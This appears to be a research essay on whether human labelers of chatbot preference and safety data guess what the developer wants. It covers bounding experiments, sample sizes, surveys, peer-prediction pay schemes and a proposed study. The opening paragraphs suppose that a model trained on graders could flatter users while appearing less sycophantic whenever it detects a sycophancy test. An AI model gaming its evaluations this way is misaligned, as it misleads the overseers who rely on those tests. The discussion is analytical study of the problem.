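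The comparison with Orne's participants is also loose, because many of them wanted the research to succeed and the argument about models assumes no such motive. That argument also implies little harm when the grader is accurate. If a program checks a mathematical answer properly, the best way for a model to pass the check is to solve the problem.

Reasoning about the grader differs from sycophancy because the grader and the user may want different things. A model that has learned to satisfy its grader might flatter users when user ratings determine its reward, but contradict them when the conversation resembles a sycophancy test. It could then look less sycophantic in tests than it is in ordinary use.

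By the same argument, if labelers choose refusals because they imagine that the company fears lawsuits, a model that works out what scores well would learn to act on that belief too. Researchers haven't shown that this happens. To test this, they would need to train models on labels from people with different beliefs about the developer, then check whether the models' reasoning about their graders differs in the same way.

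## How can a study tell a guess from an own judgment?

To find out whether labelers' guesses reach the trained model, researchers need groups of labelers who differ only in what they believe the developer wants. Developers' usual checks don't create such groups, because they compare labels with other labels without changing what labelers believe. A labeler who always guesses that the company wants refusals can pass repeat tests, agreement checks and gold items as easily as one who prefers refusals.

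Gold items can make a shared guess count as the correct answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted labeling, small groups first labeled some quotes, and the researchers then picked test questions on which most people had agreed. For one set of quotes, 13 or 14 of the 15 people agreed on each label. This is a sensible way to find clear cases, and nothing suggests that these people were guessing what anyone wanted. But if an early group shared a guess, later labelers would have to match it to pass.

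### The bounding method

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth designed their demand treatments to show how far, at most, guessing could have moved an answer. To apply their method to safety labels, a developer would first randomly divide labelers into three groups, who all rate the same texts for harm from 0 to 100. The neutral group gets the ordinary instructions. The upward group also reads that the developer expects people shown these instructions to give higher ratings than they normally would. The downward group reads the same sentence with "lower" in place of "higher". Both sentences can be true because each describes only the people who read it, so the developer doesn't have to lie.

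Suppose that the average rating is 57 in the neutral group, 60 in the upward group and 52 in the downward group, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Let $a$ be the average that labelers would give if they reported only their own judgment, and let $a^-$ and $a^+$ be the downward and upward averages. The method assumes that

$$a^- \le a \le a^+$$

so the own-judgment average lies somewhere between 52 and 60. The bounds span 8 points, or 0.32 standard deviations. The neutral average of 57 could therefore be up to 5 points too high or 3 points too low because of guesses that labelers had already made. With 390 labelers per group, each rating one text, allowing for sampling error widens the range to roughly 50–62.

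The downward cue moved ratings further than the upward one. This is weak evidence that labelers already thought the developer wanted high ratings, which would leave the upward cue less to change. The difference could also arise because labelers are reluctant to go much above 60.

The bounds depend on three assumptions, one of which is that people's responses move, on average, in the direction of the cue. De Quidt and colleagues show that the method still works if some people do the opposite, as long as those who comply outweigh them.

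The cue must also be strong enough to reverse whatever labelers already believed. Let $p_L$ measure how strongly a labeler already believes that the developer wants high ratings, from 0 for no idea to 1 for certainty. Let $p_T$ measure the strength of the downward cue in the same way. After reading the cue, the labeler's belief is

$$E[h] = \frac{p_L - p_T}{1 - p_L\,p_T}$$

A positive result means that the labeler still thinks the developer wants high ratings. Suppose the cue would make an undecided labeler 85% sure that the developer wants low ratings, so $p_T$ is 0.7. A labeler who was 75% sure of the opposite ($p_L = 0.5$) ends up at −0.31 and now leans towards thinking the developer wants low ratings. A labeler who was 95% sure ($p_L = 0.9$) ends up at +0.54 and still inflates their ratings, but by less. If most labelers are like the second one, even the downward average of 52 is above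 their own judgment, so it isn't a lower bound.

Researchers can't test this assumption directly, because nobody observes the own-judgment average. De Quidt and colleagues looked for indirect support in five earlier experiments on dividing money. Four varied how anonymous people were, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. Giving fell by about 21% on average in these experiments. The corresponding drop was 17% between the weak upward and downward cues and 42% between the strong ones. The gap between the strong cues was therefore easily wide enough to cover the average earlier effect, while the gap between the weak cues roughly matched it.

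The remaining assumption, that the cue doesn't change labelers' own judgment, is probably the hardest to meet in labeling. Someone dividing a dollar has little reason to treat a researcher's expectation as guidance on how generous to be. But a labeler who reads that the developer expects higher harm ratings may take this as a new rule, or as a sign that the developer knows about harms the labeler has missed. In either case, the 60 would no longer show the effect of guessing alone, because the labeler's own opinion would have changed too.

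A researcher who doubts the bounds can still use the gap between the two cue groups to judge how secure a conclusion is. In an earlier version of their paper, de Quidt and colleagues suggest calculating how large the existing demand effect would have to be, as a multiple of this gap, to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the developer blocks texts with an average rating of at least 50. Existing guesses would have to account for 7 of the 57 points to change that decision, or about 0.9 times the 8-point gap. If the threshold were 40, they would have to account for 17 points, or about 2.1 times the gap, and the decision to block would look fairly safe.

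Developers who can't recruit three large groups could have the same people label some items twice, adding a cue the second time. De Quidt and colleagues got similar gaps this way, and recommend adding a few repeats at the end of a study. The repeats also show which labelers respond most to cues. But a labeler who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, particularly if their employer scores them on consistency.

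### How many labelers does this take?

Under the usual standards, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting the 8-point gap in the example takes only about 150 people per group. A gap of 0.20 takes about 390, and a gap of 0.13, the average for weak cues in the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, takes about 930. Those numbers are for comparing the upward group with the downward group. If each cue does half the work, comparing one of them with the neutral group at the 0.13 level takes about 3,700 people per group.

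To show that an effect is negligible, researchers use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a limit chosen in advance. A non-significant result isn't enough, because the study may just have been too small. With a limit of 0.20 standard deviations in either direction, an equivalence test requires about 430 people per group if the true effect is zero. Woodley and colleagues had about 250 per group, which they acknowledged was somewhat too few, so they combined their three experiments for this test.

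Labelers usually rate many items each, which reduces the number of people a study needs. The reduction is limited because some people are stricter than others, so ratings by the same person are correlated. By the earlier formula for correlated guesses, a study with $m$ ratings per person and a correlation of $r$ needs $r + (1-r)/m$ times as many people as a study with one rating per person. With 20 ratings each and a correlation of 0.3, the 390 people become about 130 and the 930 become about 310. With 100 ratings each, the numbers fall only to about 120 and 285. A researcher who treated the 2,600 ratings from 130 people as independent would report a margin of error about 2.6 times too small, and could easily report an effect that doesn't exist.

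The items matter too. If all the ratings concern blood thinners, even a precise result says little about how people label legal questions.

### Why one sentence may understate the pressure

A sentence in the instructions changes what labelers think the developer wants without changing what they lose by ignoring the developer. In the earlier payoff example, the reviewer checked one item in ten, and a failed check cost the labeler $2.50 in expected income because it could lead to a ban. Suppose a sentence makes that labeler, who previously had no idea what the developer wanted, 90% sure that it wants "harmful". The expected cost of answering "acceptable" instead of "harmful" then rises from nothing to $0.20, their entire pay for the item. A Prolific participant who reads the same sentence loses nothing by answering "acceptable" if the researchers pay everyone who takes reasonable care.

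A post on a World Bank blog raised a similar doubt about the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues. The stakes were trivial, participants never met the researchers, and nobody had to worry that an answer might lose them a future benefit. By contrast, people in a development programme may have received life-changing sums and may think that their answers affect whether they get more. The post mentions firms in a business grant programme that overstated their employment to the government, and a schooling programme in which over-reporting of attendance was worse in the control group, so dependence doesn't always distort answers in the expected direction.

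De Quidt and colleagues note that people may care more or less about pleasing a firm than about pleasing a researcher. Who delivers the message could also matter. In *The good-subject effect*, a confederate told 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before the study began. They tended to respond in ways that confirmed it, though this depended partly on their attitudes towards the experiment or the experimenter. A tip from a colleague in a workers' chat group might persuade a labeler more than a line in the guidelines, but the experiment can't show this because participants heard the hypothesis only from the confederate.

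A null result on Prolific therefore can't rule out guessing among people who label for a living. A bounding study should recruit working labelers and make the cue appear to come from whoever sets their pay.

### Is it the money?

Researchers can test the role of money by varying the payment terms as well as the stated expectation. Half of the labelers in each cue group would receive full payment whatever they answered. The other half would know that a reviewer could reject their labels and withhold payment.

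If the gap between the upward and downward groups were 2 points with guaranteed pay and 10 points when pay depended on a reviewer, fear of losing money would be the likely cause. If the gap were 10 points under both kinds of pay, labelers would probably be trying to please the developer or deferring to its judgment, since complying would gain them nothing when pay was guaranteed. If there were no gap under either kind of pay, that would be evidence against guessing, provided that the cues had changed what labelers thought the developer wanted. The study would need to check this, because labelers might have skipped the sentence containing the cue.

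This design needs about 785 independent ratings in each of four groups to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between the two gaps, twice as many per group as it takes to detect a single gap of that size.

A reviewer may also change labelers' answers simply by making them read more carefully. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting labels suggested by an AI showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. Researchers can check whether extra effort explains the change by mixing in items with obvious answers. If the reviewer improves accuracy on those items but doesn't widen the gap on contested ones, effort is the better explanation.

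### Does the developer's name matter?

Researchers could vary who seems to want the labels instead of stating an expectation. One random group would label for a named AI company with a reputation for caution, another for an unnamed company, and a third for a university. All three would see identical instructions and answers. If labelers chose the ibuprofen refusal more often for the cautious company, and also said that it wanted refusals, this would be evidence of guessing. This design would resemble real guessing more closely than stating an expectation would, because labelers would have to infer for themselves what the organization wanted.

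The company's name could also affect labels through labelers' own judgment of the model. For example, some labelers might trust one company's chatbot to explain drug interactions safely but not another's. Asking them how reliable they think each chatbot is would help separate this judgment from a guess about what the company wants.

Finding no difference would be fairly weak evidence that labelers aren't guessing what the developer wants. They may assume that every AI company fears lawsuits, or recognise the company from the software or the chatbot's style. Researchers should ask labelers at the end of the study who they thought the client was before relying on such a result.

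### Asking for both answers

A more direct approach is to ask labelers both how harmful they think a text is and how harmful they think the developer would want them to say it is. Suppose a labeler submits a rating of 53, then says privately that their own view is 45 and that they think the developer wants 70. Their rating is 8 points above their own view, about a third of the 25-point distance to what they think the developer wants. If ratings stayed close to labelers' own views even when the two answers were far apart, that would be evidence against guessing.

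A study that asks labelers for both their own view and the developer's should randomize the order of the two questions. Labelers who think about the developer first may adjust their own view to match, while those who give their own view first may assume that the developer shares it. Because either effect can make the two answers similar, a close match isn't evidence of guessing.

Some researchers ask people whether they tried to please anyone. In *Incidental exposure to hedonic and healthy food features affects food preferences*, participants rated from 0 to 6 whether they had given the answers the experimenters wanted to hear, and the median was 0. But someone eager to please would be unlikely to admit it. The stronger evidence was that answers to this and three similar questions did not differ between participants who had been through the procedure being tested and those who had not.

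Asking about beliefs is most informative when researchers also randomly assign cues that change those beliefs. In Woodley and colleagues' experiment with the dollar, for example, opposite cues shifted beliefs by about 50 percentage points and average gifts by about 4 cents. If the cues affected gifts only by switching people's beliefs, each switch changed the gift by about 9 cents, or a third of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from about zero to 18 cents. That estimate could be too high, because a cue can also make people more certain of a belief they already hold, which a two-option question doesn't measure. Even so, an average effect close to zero may partly reflect the many people whose beliefs never changed.

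Comparing guesses with behaviour is less reliable when researchers haven't varied the guesses. One experiment in *A fragile effect* tested whether cues to imagine the future made people more willing to wait for money. Only 15% of the 82 participants guessed the predicted result, and 12% both guessed it and behaved as predicted. The researchers reasonably concluded that so few people could not explain the overall result. But about ten of the twelve people who guessed correctly also behaved as predicted. To tell whether guessing affected their choices, researchers would need to compare that rate with the rate among the other participants. Even if the rates differed, the reason might be that people worked out the hypothesis from their own choices.

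### People who only predict what the developer wants

Orne proposed asking a separate group to guess. In what he called a "non-experiment", people from the same population as the participants see the room and the equipment and hear the instructions, but don't go through the procedure. In a drug study, for instance, they would see the pill but not take it. They then give the answers they think they would have given as participants. Orne called these people "quasi-controls" because their answers help researchers examine the study's cues but can't be used to measure the effect of the treatment.

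For labeling, the quasi-controls would be experienced labelers who read the guidelines, gold items and payment rules, then predict which answer in each pair the developer wants. If they disagree about the ibuprofen pair, working labelers are unlikely to have shared a strong guess. If 90% of them predict the refusal, the materials contain a cue that working labelers could have followed.

Even a perfect match between predictions and labels would not prove that labelers had followed the cue, because the refusal may really be better and both groups may have seen that. Orne stressed that quasi-controls can never show that demand characteristics caused a result. They are better at providing evidence against guessing. If labelers regularly choose explanations where the quasi-controls predict refusals, they can't just be copying what the developer seems to want.

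In his hypnosis research, Orne also used simulators, people who were not hypnotised but pretended to be, and the experimenter didn't know which participants were faking. A developer could adapt this by paying some labelers to ignore their own opinions and give only the answers they think will please the developer, then mixing their work with everyone else's. If reviewers can't pick out the simulators, the project's quality checks can't detect guessing either. That result wouldn't show how many ordinary labelers guess, but the developer could no longer cite clean audits as evidence that they don't.

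Interviews after the task are Orne's third kind of quasi-control. To limit the "pact of ignorance", he suggested having someone other than the person who ran the study do the interviews. He also suggested stopping different groups at different points, because people may work out the study's purpose only near the end. For a labeling project, that would mean interviewing some people after their first day and others after a month of corrections.

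### Awareness questionnaires

*The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale* (Rubin, 2016) describes a quicker method. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with four statements, such as "I knew what the researchers were investigating in this research" (an example Rubin gives elsewhere). Researchers usually treat an average below the midpoint of 4 as a sign that participants didn't know the hypothesis.

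Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding*, gave the scale to 59 online workers who had taken part in a memory experiment. The average score was 2.70, and when an open question asked about the study's aim, participants most often answered that they had no idea. The researchers concluded that demand characteristics did not explain their results. This seems plausible for a study with an obscure purpose, but a minority could still have scored high. If the scores followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 1.57, about a fifth of people would score above 4.

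The scale suits labeling less well. Nearly all labelers know that the developer wants a helpful and harmless chatbot, so high scores would show little. The scale also measures how sure people are that they know the purpose, so a labeler who is confident but wrong about what the company wants would score high too. A low score wouldn't rule out that a labeler had picked up the company's preferences without noticing. Researchers could reword the statements to cover one type of question, such as medical advice, and check whether labelers with higher scores choose more refusals. Even if they do, this would be weak evidence of guessing, because people who favour refusals may also be more confident that the company agrees with them.

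Even when many people guess what a study is about, they may not act on the guess. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers asked people to follow particular online creators before the 2024 US elections, and found that the participants' policy views moved to the left. As many as 73% named political attitudes as one thing the study was probably about. But the effect was nearly identical among participants known to have misreported something in the study and those who had reported accurately. If a wish to please had produced the effect, it would probably have been larger among the misreporters. A developer could make a similar comparison if its software recorded whether labelers had opened the source documents they said they had read.

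### Questions that protect the person answering

Labelers may not admit to guessing if they think they could lose their job for it. In a list experiment, researchers give one random group three harmless statements, such as "I usually work in the evening", and ask only how many are true. Another group sees the same three plus "I sometimes choose the answer I think the company wants, even though I prefer the other one." If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% of labelers have admitted to guessing, but researchers can't tell which ones. This method is less precise than asking directly. With 1,000 people per group and typical variation in the counts, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

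Randomised response uses chance to hide each person's answer. The labeler rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6, and otherwise answers truthfully. If $\pi$ is the share who guess, the expected share of "yes" answers is

$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{4}{6}\,\pi$$

so 35% saying "yes" would mean that about 27.5% guess.

If either method produced a much higher figure than a direct question, this would suggest that labelers guess and hide it. A figure near zero would count against deliberate guessing, but it wouldn't rule out guesses that labelers don't notice. If a labeler admits to guessing, neither method shows how many labels they change.

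Researchers can get closer to that number by using the die for the labels themselves. Labelers would choose the refusal if they rolled a 1, the explanation if they rolled a 6, and their preferred answer otherwise, so no reviewer could hold a single choice against them. Suppose 58% choose the refusal under the normal system, but only 48% do with the die, after correcting for the forced choices. The difference would suggest that being identifiable affects what people choose, although it could also arise because some labelers find the die confusing or silly.

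### A proposed experiment

One preregistered experiment, with its plan published before any data is collected, could combine the most useful of these methods. In it, 1,050 people who already label for a living would each compare 40 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing one answer from each pair and rating how strongly they preferred it. Most pairs would be contested, like the ibuprofen pair, but a few would have an obviously better answer, to check whether labelers were making an effort.

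Before the main study, 100 quasi-controls from the same workforce would read the materials and predict which answers the developer wanted. Their predictions would show which pairs already contain a strong cue about what the developer wanted.

The researchers would then randomly assign 175 labelers to each of six groups:

| | Developer expects more cautious choices | No stated expectation | Developer expects more direct choices |
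|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay guaranteed** | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| **Reviewer decides who gets more paid work** | 175 | 175 | 175 |

If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, a study with these numbers has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between the gaps under the two kinds of pay. The reviewer should be real, or labelers may stop believing the instructions. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the design and offer the extra work to anyone the reviewer turned down, so that nobody loses income for being honest.

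After the labeling, everyone would return to ten of the contested pairs and give their own view and the view they think the developer expects, in random order. An outside team would collect these answers and promise not to show them to the developer or the vendor.

The plan should name the main comparison in advance: the gap between the cautious and direct groups on contested pairs when a reviewer decides who gets more work. It should also fix the rules for excluding people and set the limit for a negligible effect at 0.20. Several outcomes would be informative:

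| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Perceived expectations follow the cues, but labels don't | Labelers mostly report their own judgment, at least when the cue is a single sentence |
| Labels follow the cues only when a reviewer decides on further work | Labelers guess to protect their income |
| Labels follow the cues under both kinds of pay, but private views don't | Labelers want to please the developer or treat the cue as a rule |
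| Labels and private views both follow the cues | The cue changed what labelers think, or they don't trust the promise of privacy |
| The reviewer leads to more refusals in every group, whatever the cue | Labelers already believe that refusals are safer for them |

The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's 7,000 labels, using the same starting model and the same pairs, and repeat the training several times to allow for chance. They would also shuffle the labelers into six random groups and train models on those for comparison. They would attribute differences between the real groups to the cues or the pay only if those differences were clearly larger than the differences between the shuffled groups.

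Suppose 58% of choices in the cautious group and 50% in the direct group are refusals. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the two reward models will differ by about 0.32 in how they score a typical refusal against an explanation. The researchers should test this on new medical questions and on legal and financial questions that no labeler saw. If the difference also appears on the legal and financial questions, the models have learned a general preference for refusals from what labelers believed about the developer. The researchers could also have each reward model pick the best of 16 answers to every new question, to measure how often the difference in scores leads to a refusal.

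The private views would be enough to train one more reward model. If its scores were closest to those of the model for the group with guaranteed pay and no stated expectation, that would support using such labels as a record of labelers' own judgment. If its scores were far from those of all six groups' models, even labelers in that group probably didn't report what they privately thought.

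## What reduces guessing, and what does each remedy cost?

Without waiting for such an experiment, developers can change the questions, the pay, what labelers know about the client, or who does the labeling. Most ideas for these changes come from survey research, economics and simpler kinds of online work. Researchers have tried a few of them on preference or safety labels, but apparently without measuring whether labelers guessed less.

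### Asking about policy and opinion separately

The cheapest remedy is to tell labelers which question they are answering. Coyne recommends splitting a labeling task into separate parts and wording each one for its purpose. For the ibuprofen pair, a developer could ask:

| What the developer wants to know | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Which answer follows the policy | "Which answer best fits the company's policy on medical advice? If the policy doesn't cover this case, choose 'not covered'." |
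| What the labeler thinks | "Which answer do you think is better for this user? The company has no preferred answer, and your choice won't affect your pay." |
| Whether the facts are right | "Given what you know, is Answer B right about the risk of bleeding?" |
| What other people think | "Do you think most people would want a chatbot to answer this question?" |

The "not covered" option gives labelers an alternative to guessing. If 70 out of 100 labelers choose it, the developer learns that its guidelines have a gap, instead of collecting 70 guesses about how to fill it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys dramatically changes the spread of answers, so without that option many people presumably pick an answer only because they have to. The drawback is that labelers in a hurry can use the option to skip difficult pairs. If the developer penalises them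 for using it often, they have a reason to guess again.

Questions about opinion also need precise wording. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one labeler and emotionally supportive to another. A pilot test can reveal such differences before the main project starts. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare 101 papers on subjective labeling with the methods of qualitative research. They recommend running pilots and letting labelers add their own labels when the fixed ones don't fit.

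Developers can ask such questions, as DeepMind did for Sparrow and Meta's researchers did when they collected 233,319 comparisons for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. But neither team compared its labels with those from a single vague question, so their results don't show that the wording reduced guessing. Asking two questions also takes longer. And labelers have to believe that the company has no preferred answer, which is difficult if they read in the same instructions that they can be banned for poor work, as some labelers in Venezuela did.

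### Pay that doesn't depend on contested labels

Labelers are more likely to believe that promise if disagreeing with the developer costs them nothing. In the earlier payoff formula, the cost of disagreeing is proportional to the share of items that a reviewer checks. If the developer stops grading contested items, that cost disappears, however sure labelers are about what the developer wants. The developer can pay for time worked and use gold items only for questions with a settled answer, such as whether a reply misstates a dose.

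Even a few gold items catch most people who click at random. With ten yes-or-no items and a pass mark of eight, only about 5% of random clickers would pass, compared with 99% of labelers who are right 95% of the time. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives theoretical support for occasional checks. It analyzes a scheme that sometimes pays raters for agreeing with a trusted evaluator and otherwise pays them unconditionally. The scheme gave stronger incentives for accurate work than a large set of more elaborate schemes, and needed fewer trusted evaluations. On a contested question, however, the trusted evaluator would be applying the developer's opinion, so labelers would have a reason to guess it.

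This reform weakens protection against careless work, because a labeler could read the factual items properly and click through the contested ones. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) make a similar point in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* about gold items, which tend to miss workers who take shortcuts only some of the time. Developers can partly make up for this by repeating pairs, rewording prompts and swapping the order of the answers, since none of these checks requires a correct answer.

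For preference labels, accepting some random clicking in order to reduce shared guessing seems worthwhile. If a fifth of labelers click at random, a 60–40 majority for the ibuprofen explanation shrinks to 58–42. In the earlier model, a shared guess reversed the same majority, to 58–42 for the refusal.

Careless work does more damage to safety labels when harmful texts are rare. Suppose 5% of texts are harmful, one labeler judges each text, and a fifth of labelers click at random. About 14% of the texts will get a "harmful" label, and two-thirds of those labels will be wrong. A developer training a safety classifier would therefore need plenty of gold items with obvious answers, even if it stopped grading labelers on borderline texts.

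Researchers do not seem to have compared preference labels collected under the two kinds of pay, so the case for this remedy rests on the payoff argument and evidence from other kinds of work.

### Hiding the developer's name and purpose

Economists usually hide their hypothesis from participants, and a labeling vendor could similarly hide the client's name. Labelers who don't know whether the client is cautious or permissive have less to base a guess on. They may still guess, as the team in Buenos Aires did when its client left the vehicle categories open. They may imagine a typical AI company and label for that.

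Concealment also conflicts with labelers' interest in knowing what they are building. Some people would refuse to help train a surveillance system or a product that might replace them, but they can't refuse if they don't know what they are training. Labelers may also need the client's name to complain about unpaid work. Psychologists can justify some concealment because a study is short and they explain its purpose afterwards. An explanation afterwards helps much less when someone has spent six months on a project they object to.

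A reasonable compromise is to tell labelers, before they accept the work, what kind of product it is for, how the developer will use their labels, and whether they will see disturbing material. The vendor could withhold the company's name and the purpose of each batch until the end, then let labelers withdraw their labels. Withholding this information only makes sense when the developer wants labelers' own judgment, because labelers who apply a company's policy need to know as much about it as possible.

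Hiding labelers' identities from the developer raises fewer ethical objections. For contested pairs, the vendor could pass on the labels and keep the record of who gave them. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), one worker was uncomfortable sharing personal information until reassured that the recruitment platform would not pass it on. Another found it easier to be open when typing alone at a computer. These are only two interviews, and they concerned personal disclosures, not disagreement with a client. If identities were hidden, the developer would have to rely on the vendor to find careless labelers.

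### Paying for honest answers when nobody knows the right one

Developers may want to reward honesty instead of only removing the penalty for it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that standard reward model training assumes that labels follow people's true preferences, and looks for ways to motivate labelers to meet that assumption. This is hard because nobody can check whether a label matches the labeler's true preference.

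One solution is peer prediction, a family of payment schemes that score each person's answer against other people's. The simplest scheme pays for agreement, for example 10 cents for matching a randomly chosen colleague. A labeler who prefers the ibuprofen explanation, but expects 65% of colleagues to choose the refusal, earns 6.5 cents on average by choosing the refusal and 3.5 cents by being honest. The labeler now guesses what colleagues will say instead of what the developer wants, but the label is the same if the colleagues are guessing what the developer wants.

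Faltings and colleagues describe this happening in the ESP game, in which two players score points by giving an image the same label. Players chose very common words because these were easier to match, so the designers banned them. Paying for agreement can still work well when no answer is an obvious favourite. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared several social and financial incentives for online workers who analysed content. According to Faltings and colleagues, the agreement-based schemes worked best in that task, where the possible answers were about equally likely.

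#### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Each labeler gives their own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score of a respondent $i$ who gives answer $a$ in a form equivalent to

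$$\text{score}_i = \underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a}}_{\text{information score}} + \ \alpha\underbrace{\sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_{ik}}{\bar{x}_k}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, $y_{ik}$ is the share respondent $i$ predicted, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The information score is positive if an answer is more common than predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and $\alpha$ is its weight.

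Suppose 60 out of 100 labelers choose the ibuprofen explanation and predict an even split. The other 40 choose the refusal and predict that 65% will do the same. The average prediction for the explanation is then about 43%, well below the actual 60%. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are:

| Labeler's choice | Predicted share for the refusal | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
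| Explanation | 50% | +0.32 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| Refusal | 65% | −0.33 | −0.13 | −0.46 |

The developer would convert the scores into bonuses on top of a fixed wage. The scheme works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers the explanation will usually predict more support for it than other people do, and will therefore expect its actual support to exceed the average prediction. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large group whose members start with the same beliefs, anyone who expects the others to answer honestly maximizes their expected score by doing the same.

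But the scheme rewards an honest answer to whatever question labelers think they are answering. If they all read "Which is better?" as "Which would the company prefer?", it will reward them for accurately reporting what they think the company would prefer. It also doesn't penalize a whole group for guessing. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores always add up to zero, so labelers who all choose refusals earn the same in total as labelers who are all honest.

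#### Tests on real tasks

Faltings and colleagues tested several payment schemes on Mechanical Turk workers, who counted the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34, but the researchers told some workers that such images contained 60 on average. They also tried their own scheme, the Peer Truth Serum, which pays for agreement but pays more when the matching answer is uncommon:

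$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases} c / R(a) & \text{if the answer matches a colleague's} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R(a)$ is the share of earlier answers that were $a$, and $c$ is a constant. If 80% of earlier medical labels were refusals and $c$ is 4 cents, matching on a refusal pays 5 cents and matching on an explanation pays 20 cents. A labeler who thinks 30% of colleagues will choose the explanation this time expects to earn 6 cents by choosing it and 3.5 cents by choosing the refusal.

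In the experiment, the researchers simplified this to 1 cent for a match close to the current average and 6 cents for any other match. The table shows how far the average count was from the truth:

| Payment | Error without the hint | Error with the hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Bonus for agreement | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| Peer Truth Serum | Not tested | 0.80 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 |

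The Peer Truth Serum was the only bonus that significantly reduced the error among workers who saw the misleading hint (p = 0.009). Its advantage over the agreement bonus was less certain (p = 0.06). The Bayesian Truth Serum did badly even without the hint, apparently because it confused people. Under it, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes.

The success of the Peer Truth Serum may not carry over to preference labels. The photograph had a correct answer that careful workers could converge on. Workers may also have inferred from the payment rule that the average was wrong, since they were offered six times as much for a match on a different answer. The researchers had planted the bias themselves, so they knew which answers to pay less for. A developer would first have to find out how its labelers were biased.

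Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a simpler scheme for comparisons and named RLHF as one use. Labelers just choose between two answers and make no predictions. Suppose there is also an Answer C, and code each choice as 1 if the labeler prefers the first answer in the pair and −1 otherwise. A labeler who compares A with B receives

$$s_{AB}\,s_{CB} - s_{AB}\,s_{CA}$$

where two colleagues supply the comparisons of C with B and C with A. Someone who prefers A to B has some reason to think that B is weak and A is strong. They should therefore expect C to do better against B than against A, which makes an honest report pay. Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium under their assumptions, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. Their scheme also favoured honesty when they applied it to existing data on sushi preferences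 and music listening, but they didn't try it on chatbot answers.

A shared guess about the developer can defeat this scheme. Suppose honest labelers prefer B to C and C to A by 60–40, and B to A by 70–30. Their average score across the three pairs is 0.08. If they all instead follow the ranking they think the company wants, they never contradict one another and average 0.67. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the answers look alike until someone compares them, whereas anyone can spot a refusal at a glance. Gao and colleagues show that peer prediction can't avoid this weakness when people can coordinate on easily observed signals about the items.

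Lehmann (2024) reviews truth serums in general, calls for more experiments, and notes that most of the schemes are too complex to explain easily to participants. Until someone tests these schemes on preference labels, developers have better reason to stop punishing disagreement than to adopt a complicated bonus.

### Asking labelers to reflect on their own standpoint

Arzberger and colleagues tried reflexive annotating, in which labelers consider how their background affects their judgment. They wanted to record where value judgments come from, but the method might also reduce guessing. A labeler who is thinking about their own experience of taking blood thinners may pay less attention to what an AI company would like.

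Thirty workers on Prolific first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. Afterwards they highlighted passages, linked them to aspects of their identity, and explained the connection. Five workers also gave one-hour interviews.

Some people reconsidered their judgments. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair" but noticed on reflection that asking for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. Others acknowledged that they knew little about disability or the experiences of ethnic minorities.

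The prompt may itself encourage guessing. Through the tool, the researchers asked workers how their social identity had shaped their perception, which implies that it had. They had also deliberately filled both texts with cues about fairness. A worker who wanted to please them could easily guess that they hoped to hear about identity and injustice. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the worker who changed her mind had thought more carefully or had realised what the researchers were looking for. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts sometimes produced "performative engagement". Paying labelers for richer interpretations, as Wan, Wang and colleagues suggest, could make this worse.

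A more neutral prompt would be "What, if anything, in your own experience affected this choice?", with "nothing" as a possible answer. The developer could show the prompt to a random half of labelers and check whether it shifted their labels in one direction.

Reflection is also expensive and sometimes upsetting. Workers spent an average of 32 minutes on the task at £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. One described returning to emotional childhood memories, and another felt guilty about her advantages. Some gave minimal answers, such as "Women". Detailed accounts of people's backgrounds can also make them identifiable, which might discourage the disagreement the developer wants to hear.

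### Would AI labelers solve the problem?

An AI labeler has no income to protect, so it has no financial reason to guess what the developer wants. But it may apply the developer's wishes more uniformly than people do. In Constitutional AI, the model interprets the developer's principles using what it learned from human writing, which Coyne thinks may reflect community standards, independent moral reasoning or a mixture of the two.

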